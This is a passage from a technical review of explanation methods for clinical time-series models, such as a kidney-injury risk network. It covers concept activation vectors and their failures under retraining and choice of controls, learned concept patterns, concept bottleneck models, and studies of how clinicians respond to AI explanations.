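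The researchers then examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate with random photographs as controls, and 60% to 75% accurate with photographs that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. But the labelled controls made the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should be opposites, more similar to each other than to those for any other concept. Both CAVs came from comparisons with lesions without visible vessels, so both probably encoded "vessels present". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the TCAV scores for the medical concepts could not be interpreted, even though they looked plausible and mostly agreed across layers.

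Similarly, if the NSAID and antibiotic concepts use many of the same untreated AKI patients as controls, their CAVs may share a direction that has nothing to do with either drug. One can check for this by asking a doctor which pairs of concepts should be similar, opposite or unrelated, then comparing those answers with the cosine between every pair of CAVs. If two CAVs are unexpectedly similar, their concepts need a new set of controls.

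### Layers that disagree

Each layer of a network has its own CAV, and results from different layers can conflict. In the artificial images, classifiers identified every shape with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how well layers agree on the direction, using a score from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. But 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

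Such conflicts don't mean that one of the layers is wrong. The researchers prove that CAVs in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats along the CAV, which is very unusual. CAVs with the same name in different layers therefore probably capture different aspects of the concept. For the kidney model, a user should compute the concept's influence in all three recurrent layers. If the sign differs between layers, the overall direction of the concept's effect is unresolved.

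### Retraining: repeat the test on new copies of the network

Because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, two copies of a network can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested whether concept results survive retraining. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of an electrocardiogram. They used 84 recordings, each about a day long. The original copy of the network had an AUROC of 0.976 on unseen patients.

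They used the database's labels to define three concepts: irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and time from a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at three depths, giving nine results, and built 200 CAVs from random subsamples for each result.

First, they checked for confounding. Irregular timing is part of the definition of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing might detect the diagnosis rather than the timing itself. They rebuilt every CAV using only windows without atrial fibrillation, and three of the nine results changed. One reversed direction, one lost significance and one became significant.

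They then trained four more copies with different random seeds and repeated the controlled analysis on each. The table shows how many of the five copies had a significant positive or negative result.

| Concept | Depth | Positive | Negative | Not significant | Classification in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversed |
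| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicated |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversed |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversed |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicated |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversed |

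Three results replicated, four reversed direction and two were inconclusive. One replication is doubtful because the study's rule requires a significant result in the original copy, and the middle-depth result for rhythm changes was not significant there. Under a strict reading of the rule, that result is inconclusive, which leaves two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results. For each reversal, at least two of the four new copies contradicted the original, so none depends on a single odd copy.

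The 200 CAVs per result all came from the same trained copy, so a very small p-value shows only that the result is stable within that copy. A reversal between copies is less serious if the concept's influence is weak, but TCAV counts only the signs of effects, and the study doesn't report their size. Each result may also be correct for its own copy. A hospital that wants to explain its installed model therefore doesn't need matching results from other copies, but it should repeat the concept tests whenever the model is retrained. A general claim, such as that networks of this kind learn to use irregular timing, does need consistent results across copies.

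The study tested only five copies of one network design on one database, so it can't show how often reversals happen in general. Its network is also convolutional and reads each ten-second window separately, whereas the kidney model carries a hidden state through a whole admission.

### Why the heat maps did not match the concepts

Jennah and colleagues also compared two of the concepts with two feature attribution methods, SHAP (the approach behind KernelSHAP) and Grad-CAM (which uses gradients to make a heat map from a convolutional layer). They measured the correlation between the total size of the attribution in each window and the concept's value in that window.

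| Method | Irregular timing | Abnormal beats |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| SHAP | 0.012 | 0.053 |

All four correlations were close to zero. Only the one between Grad-CAM and abnormal beats was nominally significant (p = 0.04), and it accounted for about 0.1% of the variation.

This doesn't show that either method failed. The comparison uses only the total size of the attribution, while a heat map is meant to show which parts of the window matter. A map could highlight the right beats and still have the same total in every window. TCAV instead measures how sensitive the output is to the concept. The researchers also used only windows that the network had correctly identified as atrial fibrillation. Nearly all of these have irregular timing, which leaves less variation for a correlation to detect.

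### Retraining a kidney model

The closest evidence for recurrent kidney models concerns their predictions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training 15 versions of the model that DeepMind published in 2019, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent cell. Their accuracy was almost the same, with AUPRCs between 34.6% and 36.6% after adjusting for how common AKI is.

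The researchers then changed the recorded times of tests, which partly reflect ward routine because most patients have creatinine measured in the morning. This reversed some of each network's decisions, but the affected cases were mostly different from one seed to another. Equally accurate kidney models can therefore depend on ward routine in different ways, and the influence of a concept such as close monitoring could also differ between them.

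Some variation can also come from the explanation method. When Yeo and colleagues kept a clinical model fixed and retrained only their dictionary of patterns, the matched patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Researchers can separate the two sources by first measuring how much concept scores vary between CAVs for one network, then how much they vary between networks.

The retraining check involves training at least five copies of the model on the same data with different seeds, then building new CAVs for each copy from the same example patients. The CAVs can't be compared across copies, because the same unit may play a different role in each, so the comparison uses the classifiers' accuracy, the size and sign of the concept's influence, and the change in risk when the concept is removed.

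### Manipulation: let someone else choose the controls

Someone can also deliberately distort a result through the choice of controls. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV depends as much on the non-concept examples as on the concept examples, although users often choose the non-concept examples rather arbitrarily. If the CAV is the difference between two averages, moving the control average changes its direction as much as moving the concept average does. The researchers showed on an image classifier that someone who controls the non-concept data can push the TCAV scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1 without changing the network or its predictions.

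An earlier study, *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), altered the concept examples instead. Changes to photographs of stripes made a network appear insensitive to stripes in layers where stripes had mattered before. Random noise in the concept photographs also changed the scores, so poor data could accidentally distort a result.

Both studies are worst-case demonstrations on images. With hospital records, someone who can't invent patients could still manipulate the result by choosing which ones to include from tens of thousands of admissions. For example, a company that wanted to show that its model ignores a patient's sex could try many control groups and publish the one with the weakest result.

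An auditor should therefore ask for the exact selection rule, draw new controls with it, and then repeat the test with several other reasonable control groups, such as random patients, patients matched on severity of illness, and patients who received a different drug. If the influence changes sign between control groups, the result depends on the choice of controls, and a single published score is not enough to judge the model.

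## Combining feature scores and concept scores

Mincu and colleagues recommended neither feature scores nor concept scores over the other. They thought that both could be useful, and suggested using feature scores to find which readings move a concept score, for example which vital signs an infection has affected. They did not try this. The suggestion belongs to a more general argument for using both kinds of explanation, which has three premises:

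1. Feature scores and concept scores answer different questions.
2. Each can expose errors in the other.
3. A doctor needs both readings to check and a clinical state to act on.

### How far the premises hold

A feature score shows how the risk depends on an entry in the chart, while a concept score shows whether the hidden state contains a clinical state, or how the risk responds to it. But the network computes its hidden state from the inputs, so a concept can't add information that the record lacks. In the two-unit network, deleting the hour-1 dose and removing the drug direction from the hidden state lower the risk by the same 0.176. When a single input records the concept, as here, a feature method that covers earlier hours makes the concept test unnecessary. A separate concept test is useful only for a state such as infection, which has small effects on dozens of inputs. An analyst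 could occlude all of those inputs together, but would first have to know which ones they are, whereas a CAV requires only example patients.

Feature scores and concept scores can reveal each other's errors. Same-hour occlusion gives no score to a painkiller given the day before, but a concept test that finds the drug in the hidden state would alert the analyst to the omission. Feature scores can also show that a CAV named after a drug responds mostly to creatinine.

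Agreement between two unreliable explanations is stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a network is as likely to use a concept as not, and each method is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and both methods indicate that the network uses the concept, the probability that it does is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If they always err together, the probability stays at 70%. Gradient scores and concept influence are closer to the second case, because both use the same slope of the risk and shrink when it flattens. Occlusion and a CAV have less in common, although correlated measurements can mislead both. Disagreement is often more useful than agreement, because it gives the analyst something specific to investigate.

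Agreement is also easy to find after the fact, because a list of ten inputs nearly always contains something a doctor can connect with a given concept. In the 2020 study, one patient's gradient list seemed to point to infection, but pain or bleeding also changes the heart rate, and nobody counted the sedative and two laxatives on the list against the match. The remedy is to write down, before computing anything, which inputs should and should not move the concept score.

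The clinical premise, that doctors need to see both readings and concepts, is the easiest to accept. A doctor can check in the chart whether creatinine was 2.1, but a list of readings leaves her to work out the diagnosis herself. A concept score alone gives her nothing to look up. Still, concept scores may not be the only way to show doctors what they need. A well-written summary of the top readings might do as well, and a model built from clinical concepts might need neither method.

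### Applying feature methods to the concept score

If an analyst simply prints the two explanations side by side, the reader has to guess how they fit together. The following procedure connects them:

1. Score the inputs. Remove each reading, rerun the network from that hour, and record the change in risk.
2. Score the concept. Measure its presence at the prediction time, and the change in risk after removing it from the hidden state.
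3. Score the inputs again, this time for their effect on the concept. Remove each reading as before, but record the change in the concept score.

The last step takes almost no extra computation, because the reruns in the first step already produce the hidden states. It works best with the unnormalised projection on the CAV:

projection at hour t = a_t · v

The presence score is normalized by the length of the hidden state. Removing a creatinine reading changes that length, so it would change the presence score even if the CAV had nothing to do with creatinine.

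In the two-unit network, the correct direction for drug exposure is (0, 1), and the projection at hour 4 is simply m, or 0.729. Only the hour-1 dose matters. Removing it lowers the projection to 0, while removing any creatinine reading leaves it unchanged. With the confounded direction (0.6, 0.8), which arises when exposed patients also have higher creatinine, the projection is

0.6 × 0.976 + 0.8 × 0.729 = 1.169

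Removing the hour-4 creatinine now lowers the drug exposure score to 0.947. This score should not depend on creatinine, so the drop reveals the confounding, which redrawing the example patients would not detect.

The same fall in score could be correct for another concept. For example, a score for kidney stress caused by a drug should respond both to the dose and to the later rise in creatinine. If removing the dose had no effect, the score would be measuring kidney function in general. The analyst therefore needs to predict, for each concept, which inputs should affect its score.

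Gradients can replace occlusion in the third step. The gradient of the projection with respect to input i is u_i · v, where u_i is again the direction in which the input moves the hidden state. Splitting u_i into a part along the CAV and a part at right angles to it gives

gradient of input i = concept influence × (u_i · v) + remainder

The first term is the effect on the risk through the concept, and the remainder is the effect through all other directions. In the two-unit network with the correct CAV, the gradient of a dose is entirely in the first term, and the gradient of creatinine is entirely in the remainder. In the kidney model, this split would show whether a fast heart rate raises the predicted risk as part of an infection pattern or in some other way. However, a tilted CAV assigns part of the effect to the wrong term.

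The same idea works for changes over time. Mincu and colleagues note that their influence score can't relate a change in the prediction to a change in the concept, and suggest Hardt and colleagues' temporal integrated gradients as a starting point. Applying this method to the projection would show which results since the morning round had raised the infection score.

Related inputs, such as temperature and white cell count for infection, need joint removal here too.

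One can also go in the opposite direction, from the concept to the readings. In *ConceptCF*, Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept's score doesn't explain why the model made a decision. Their method splits a single signal into concepts such as trend, average level and scale, changes these until the predicted class changes, and then rebuilds the signal. It produces the altered signal and a statement such as "the class would change if the movement were larger". This requires a formula that rebuilds the signal exactly from its concepts, and no such formula exists for rebuilding a hospital chart from a concept like "infection".

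### Concepts that form a region

A CAV relies on a flat boundary between the concept examples and the controls, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that one exists. Suppose a network recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer must separate the four animals, but tigers and zebras may lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two. No flat boundary then separates striped animals from plain ones. The same problem could arise for infection if a network represents pneumonia and urinary infections in different regions.

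Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), therefore represent a concept by a region of the hidden state, which may consist of several clusters. They start from a measure of similarity between two states, called a kernel, which typically falls as the distance grows. The concept density of a state a is

density(a) = average similarity to concept examples - average similarity to controls

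The density is positive where concept examples are more common and negative where controls are more common. A support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, then marks out the region. To find which inputs matter to the concept, the researchers apply an ordinary feature method to the density rather than to the classifier, because the classifier's yes-or-no output has no useful gradient. This is the third step of the procedure above, with the density in place of the projection.

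The method was tested on three image and signal datasets. One consists of single heartbeats from electrocardiograms, which a convolutional network classifies as normal or abnormal. The concepts were four categories of beat labelled by cardiologists, each with 200 examples and 200 controls. The region classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones on new heartbeats, especially in the deeper layers.

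Crabbé and van der Schaar's global score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. On heartbeats, this score correlated at 0.99 with the true share of examples showing the concept, compared with 0.74 for the standard TCAV score. The comparison is not quite fair to TCAV, which is meant to measure whether a concept raises the output, not how common it is. The correlations also rest on only eight pairs, from two classes and four concepts. Because the new score measures only a concept's presence, it can't show whether the network uses the concept. In the network of Schrouff and colleagues that encoded the colour of bars without using it, the score would reflect how many bars were red, and a reader might mistake that for evidence that colour mattered.

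The researchers also compared feature scores for each heartbeat concept with ordinary feature scores for the prediction, using integrated gradients for both. The correlations were between -0.05 and 0.02. They take this as a good sign because concept-level scores should not simply repeat the ordinary ones, but random scores would also show almost no correlation. Related concepts in the other datasets provide better evidence. In bird photographs, the scores for striped and solid back patterns had a correlation of -0.86, as one would expect of opposite patterns on the same part of the bird.

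A test on prostate cancer comes closest to having a known answer. The researchers trained a network on records of 171,942 men to predict death from the disease. The network received two Gleason scores, which rate how abnormal the tumour tissue looks, but not the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors calculate from them. Classifiers could still predict each grade from the network's last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the feature scores for the grades correctly ranked the Gleason scores highest overall. For this task the researchers used a linear kernel, which turns the density into a projection on the difference between the two group averages, so the result also supports the procedure with an ordinary CAV. But the network had only a handful of inputs and no time dimension, which made the right inputs easy to find.

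For the kidney model, a region could capture a concept that a linear classifier misses, but it would not remove confounding. Its more flexible boundary can also fit chance differences more closely, which is a risk with only 65 NSAID patients.

### Learned patterns with their own variables and hours

The temporal island sparse autoencoder of Yeo and colleagues learns 1,280 recurring patterns from a trained model's hidden states and does not need example patients. Each pattern comes with a set of variables and a time span, which provide part of the third step of the procedure.

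The autoencoder first arranges the model's hidden states in a grid, with one cell for each hour and variable, and learns to rebuild the grid from the patterns. Each pattern uses at most five variables for encoding and three for rebuilding. Up to four bell-shaped time windows, called "islands", mark when the pattern is active, and a small network sets their positions and widths for each patient. A separate selector then learns which islands are enough to reproduce the model's prediction.

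For one patient in the mortality task, the selected patterns included chronic kidney disease around hour 20 (urea, blood creatinine and urine creatinine), acute kidney injury around hour 33 (urea, creatinine and urine output) and coma around hour 46. With a heat map of single readings, the doctor would have to piece together that sequence.

Some patterns are harder to interpret. One for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps only because diabetic patients often have acidosis. No pattern can include an NSAID because none is among the 135 variables. A doctor who suspects one of these painkillers would still need a CAV on a model that receives the drug orders.

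#### Deletion scores

Deleting the 26 highest-ranked patterns shifted the predicted risk by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 patterns chosen at random. The table compares the patterns, converted into scores for single readings, with the best other method under each of the three removal rules introduced earlier. It gives the average change in the prediction, where higher is better.

| Removal rule | Method | Discrete transformer | Same, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
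|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's nearest other value | Learned patterns | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| | Best other method | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Delete the entry | Learned patterns | 0.197 | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| | Best other method | 0.191 | 0.069 | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.252 |
| Median for that variable | Learned patterns | 0.092 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
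| | Best other method | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.106 |

The patterns rank first on four models under the first removal rule, on two under the second and on one under the third. Their leads under the second and third rules are all within the margin of error. The headline result therefore depends on the choice of removal rule. Yeo and colleagues chose theirs because it produces the most realistic records. When they applied a mortality model and its patterns from MIMIC-III to later admissions at the same hospital, recorded in MIMIC-IV, the patterns' score fell less than that of integrated gradients (from 0.149 to 0.130, compared with 0.086 to 0.045).

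Readability and faithfulness partly conflict. Removing the time windows hardly changed the deletion score on the MIMIC-III mortality task (from 0.149 to 0.145), so the windows mainly help the reader. Dropping the rule that keeps each pattern within one organ system raised the score to 0.184, but only 37% of patterns then had at least two variables from the same system, compared with 92% under the rule. The researchers accepted somewhat lower faithfulness to get concepts that a doctor can recognise.

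#### What the clinicians rated

Four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of the pattern labels. For each label they saw the pattern's three main variables, its association with mortality and up to ten example patients, the same information the language model had used to write the label. The average ratings were high (4.07 to 4.40 out of 5), and no label got the lowest rating, but agreement between raters on individual labels was only fair. Six labels received a 2 from at least one rater. Raters often complained that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock. The ratings therefore show that most labels fit their patterns, but not that the model uses those patterns, which the deletion tests examine.

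For each of 50 patients, the same clinicians compared two written explanations, one based on the patterns and one on integrated gradients. By majority vote, they preferred the patterns for reasoning in clinical concepts in 39 cases and integrated gradients in 4, with 7 ties. They also preferred the patterns for usefulness in deciding what to do, by 23 to 9 with 18 ties. On faithfulness, the vote was 4 to 4 with 42 ties. The clinicians agreed on individual patients at close to chance level for concepts and faithfulness, partly because one of them declared a tie in 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons and another never did.

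An ablation then tested the source of the advantage on concepts by varying the information available to the program that wrote the explanations. A language model judged the same 50 patients again.

| Pattern explanation | Integrated-gradients explanation | Patterns preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | Single readings | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Without labels | Single readings | 24 | 23 | 3 |
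| Without labels, with statistics across patients | Single readings | 31 | 19 | 0 |
| With labels | Readings that a language model had first grouped and described | 11 | 39 | 0 |

The advantage disappears without labels, and when a language model first groups the top readings into concepts for the individual patient, the feature method is preferred by a wide margin. This supports the premise that readers want clinical states, but it weakens the case for obtaining them from the hidden state. Such preferences are also poor evidence about the risk model, because a language model can group any set of readings into a convincing "respiratory failure", whether or not the risk model combines them that way. The patterns at least passed a deletion test under one rule, while the free-form summary had no test of its own.

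### Models with concepts built in

A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, first estimates a list of named concepts and then computes the outcome from those estimates alone. If the final step is a weighted sum, each concept's influence is its weight, so there is no need to fit a CAV.

Crabbé and van der Schaar object that developers must choose the concepts before training, and so must already know which ones matter. They also mention doubts about the reliability of the resulting interpretations. One known problem is that a concept estimate is a continuous number, so the model can learn to encode unrelated information about the outcome in small differences in its value. A bigger obstacle for the kidney model is that training would need labels for drug-induced kidney stress at each hour, and these would have to come from the same indirect rules that define a CAV, such as an NSAID order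 followed by AKI. A poor definition would then affect the model itself and not only its explanation.

Feature scores remain useful in a model with a concept bottleneck. The bottleneck removes the need to search for a concept in the hidden state, but it does not explain how the model gets from the readings to the concept. A doctor who sees an estimate of 0.8 for infection will want to know which readings produced it, which requires applying occlusion or gradients to the concept estimate.

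*INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) puts the concepts in the network's inputs. Expert rules convert the raw record into named intervals before the model receives it. For example, a run of high glucose results becomes one "high glucose" state with a start and an end, and a falling enzyme level becomes a "decreasing" trend. The rule base's 159 definitions produce 506 named concepts. A transformer takes the resulting sequence from the first 48 hours of an admission and predicts six outcomes over the following 12 days.

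On 57,078 admissions of patients with diabetes in MIMIC-IV, the better of two versions reached an average AUPRC of 0.672, compared with 0.627 for the strongest neural baseline. For kidney complications, defined as a creatinine of at least 4.0 mg/dl or twice the admission value, it scored 0.790, compared with 0.729 for the best baseline, the recurrent network GRU-D. Named concepts can therefore aid interpretation without reducing accuracy, but they don't explain the gain. When Oded and Shahar replaced the expert states with plain bins based on standard deviations, the AUPRC was 0.676. Reducing every interval to a single second lowered it to 0.593, so the duration of each state helps the prediction.

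Named inputs also don't make the model self-explanatory. The transformer combines them through 1.85 million weights, so Oded and Shahar still need a gradient-based method to score them. Averaged over 300 patients, severely low albumin, a well-known warning sign, had the highest positive score for death. Oded and Shahar caution that the scores measure local sensitivity and don't fully explain an individual prediction. They have yet to test whether retraining changes the scores, and they report no deletion test. Correlated inputs and saturation can distort these scores, just as they distort scores for raw readings.

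The expert rules introduce errors of their own. Glucose results of 260 and 300 mg/dl become the same state, so no explanation can distinguish them. About 8% of the measurements that define states lie close to a cut-off, where a small error could change the label. In a sample of 500 admissions, randomly deleting a tenth of the measurements reduced the overlap between the original and recomputed trends to 86%. A doctor who sees "rising creatinine" in an explanation would therefore still want to see the readings behind it. The rule makes them easy to trace, which is an advantage over a CAV. However, experts have to write new rules for every disease and patient group.

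## Evidence from clinicians who use the explanations

Deletion and retraining tests can show whether an explanation matches the model, but not whether it helps a doctor. Testing that requires studies of clinicians, which often mix three outcomes: whether clinicians like an explanation, whether they understand the model better after seeing it, and whether their decisions improve. A doctor may like a clear chart but learn nothing about the model from it, or may understand the model well and still follow it when it is wrong.

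### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine a model that updates the risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes and raises an alarm for a patient they weren't worried about. They asked the emergency clinicians to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who looked well.

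The clinicians wanted to know which variables drove a prediction so that they could compare the prediction with their own judgement. Those in intensive care also wanted to see what had changed in the patient, which temporal integrated gradients aim to show. Many worried about alarm fatigue and suggested that the model report its certainty and give no alert when that certainty was low. Seeing similar past patients seemed useful for a diagnosis but not for an urgent alert. The researchers add that an explanation should help a clinician decide what to do next. A patient's age may strongly affect the prediction, but highlighting it does not help if the treatment is the same at every age.

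The clinicians were describing their expectations, because none of them had a working explanation to try. Most already knew something about machine learning. They also said they would keep using a model only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients.

Studies of actual displays report similar preferences. In *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, clinicians preferred heat maps that combine vital signs with their contributions to the risk, although these were less clear at first sight than the alternatives. With bar charts, they had to match the contributions to the raw values. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked charts of SHAP scores, although one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." They also wanted normal ranges and a better view of trends.

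Many of the cardiovascular staff also felt that the scores matched their clinical experience, but if a model is flawed, a faithful explanation of it should look odd to a doctor.

### Whether clinicians understand the model better

In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) examined understanding more directly. Their method picks a small, varied set of examples that show how a time-series model behaves, for instance when a trend changes or a value leaves its normal range. They showed three intensive care clinicians examples from a model that forecasts heart rate, chosen by INSIGHTS, by an older method called ProtoDash, or at random.

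The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever examples they saw, even though they learned almost nothing from the random ones. They commented on more kinds of behaviour when they saw the INSIGHTS examples, such as how the model handled oscillations. One clinician noticed that it relied heavily on the last three readings, which fits how the model weights its inputs. The clinicians still wanted feature importance or a heat map to help them understand individual predictions. Three interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, but they do show that clinicians can trust a model without understanding it.

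The researchers also gave 103 students a test with a right answer. After seeing examples from a simple model of stock prices, the students picked the model's prediction from three options. They were right 77% of the time with INSIGHTS and 68% with ProtoDash, compared with 33% for guessing, though the difference between the methods could be chance (p = 0.08). A similar test would suit the kidney model. Doctors could study explanations of some predictions and then guess how the predicted risk would change in a new patient after a high creatinine result or a dose of a painkiller.

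### The hypoxaemia study

The best-known study of clinical decisions made with an updating risk estimate is *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017). It presents Prescience, a model built from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. During an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that the patient's blood oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes.

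The display shows how much each feature contributes to this risk. In one example, the odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the usual level. A normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2. Another view stacks the contributions over time, so a doctor can trace a sudden rise in risk to the feature behind it.

Five anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk. Each used Prescience in about half of the tasks and saw only the ordinary record in the rest. Nobody judged the same case twice. The table gives the AUROC for each condition.

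| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery (198 tasks) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery (523 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly did better with help, but the design can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because the help always included both. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the model's risk would have scored 0.81 during surgery, slightly more than the group scored with help. As Lundberg and colleagues note, when the anaesthetists moved away from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded them to take the risk seriously, but showing that would require a comparison with anaesthetists who saw only the risk.

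Lundberg and colleagues also estimate that anaesthetists who now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events could anticipate 30% with Prescience. They assumed the 15%, and the replays can't show whether anyone would have prevented an event. Hypoxaemia followed about a third of the time points in the test. It is much rarer in ordinary surgery, so a larger share of alarms would be false there.

### Experiments that separate explanation from prediction

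In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images.

Seeing the model's prediction reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The explanation made the clinicians slightly more confident but didn't significantly change their trust in the model or how far they moved towards its estimates. With only ten participants, a benefit of several days could easily have gone undetected. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, because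 the conditions came in a fixed order.

The effect of the explanations varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

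*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Each doctor saw 12 cases with one of four displays: the prediction and its confidence alone, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images, or a rationale in clinical terms written by a language model. The rationale describes visible signs, such as an irregular border, but it is not a concept score, because the language model wrote it to support the classifier's answer without using the classifier's hidden state.

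Without AI, the doctors named the right condition first in 11.5% of cases. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the written rationale. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. In the 2025 paper, however, the difference between these two displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). With about 38 doctors per display, the experiment could not reliably detect moderate differences.

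Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of resilience, but the doctors started near 11%, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. The 623 members of the public in a parallel experiment had an easier task, distinguishing melanoma from a harmless mole, and started at about 70%. The table shows the change in their accuracy with each display, in percentage points.

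| Display | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | -14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | -15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | -17.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | -21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow the AI more often, rather than helping them judge when to follow it.

People with medical training can show the same pattern. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was correct in 73% of cases, the average gain was about 3.3 points. The students also treated AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

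The average gain from explanations depends on how often the AI is right, which matters for alerts because many are false. If the same effects applied to an alert system in which only one alert in three was correct, explanations would lower accuracy by about 1.2 points on average. If 44% of alerts were correct, explanations would not change average accuracy. These figures are only illustrative, because students making diagnoses may respond differently from doctors on a ward. Still, a hospital should know what share of its alerts are false before it adds persuasive explanations.

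Even correct explanations may not help. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation, and misleading ones reduced it.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) tested whether experienced doctors use explanations to catch bad recommendations by recording where they looked during simulated cases. The doctors spent more time looking at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they paid no more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how long they looked at it, so such ratings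 are a poor substitute for observing what doctors do.

### The dispute over individual decisions

The clinicians in Toronto saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods can't justify decisions about individual patients. They accept that explanations can help developers study a model's behaviour across many cases. For a single patient, though, a doctor has no reliable way to tell whether the explanation is right, so she has to rely on intuition. If a heat map covers the kidney, she may assume that the model recognised a kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation of the model, both at the hospital that built it and elsewhere,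 as a more direct route to safety. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) also warns against requiring explanations that another method produces after the fact.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, reply that validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of these systems. The journal version adds that the heat-map problem mostly concerns images, because a pixel means nothing by itself, while an entry in a health record, such as a glucose result, has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights glucose and body mass index, a doctor may be able to tell whether the prediction is sensible.

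This is a fair point about the inputs, but it doesn't make their scores correct. Doctors know what a warming blanket is, but they can't tell from its place at the top of the 2020 occlusion ranking why it matters to the model. The reply is weakest for concept scores. A direction labelled "infection" raises the same doubt as the heat map over the kidney, because a doctor can't see whether the network represents infection or something that accompanies it.

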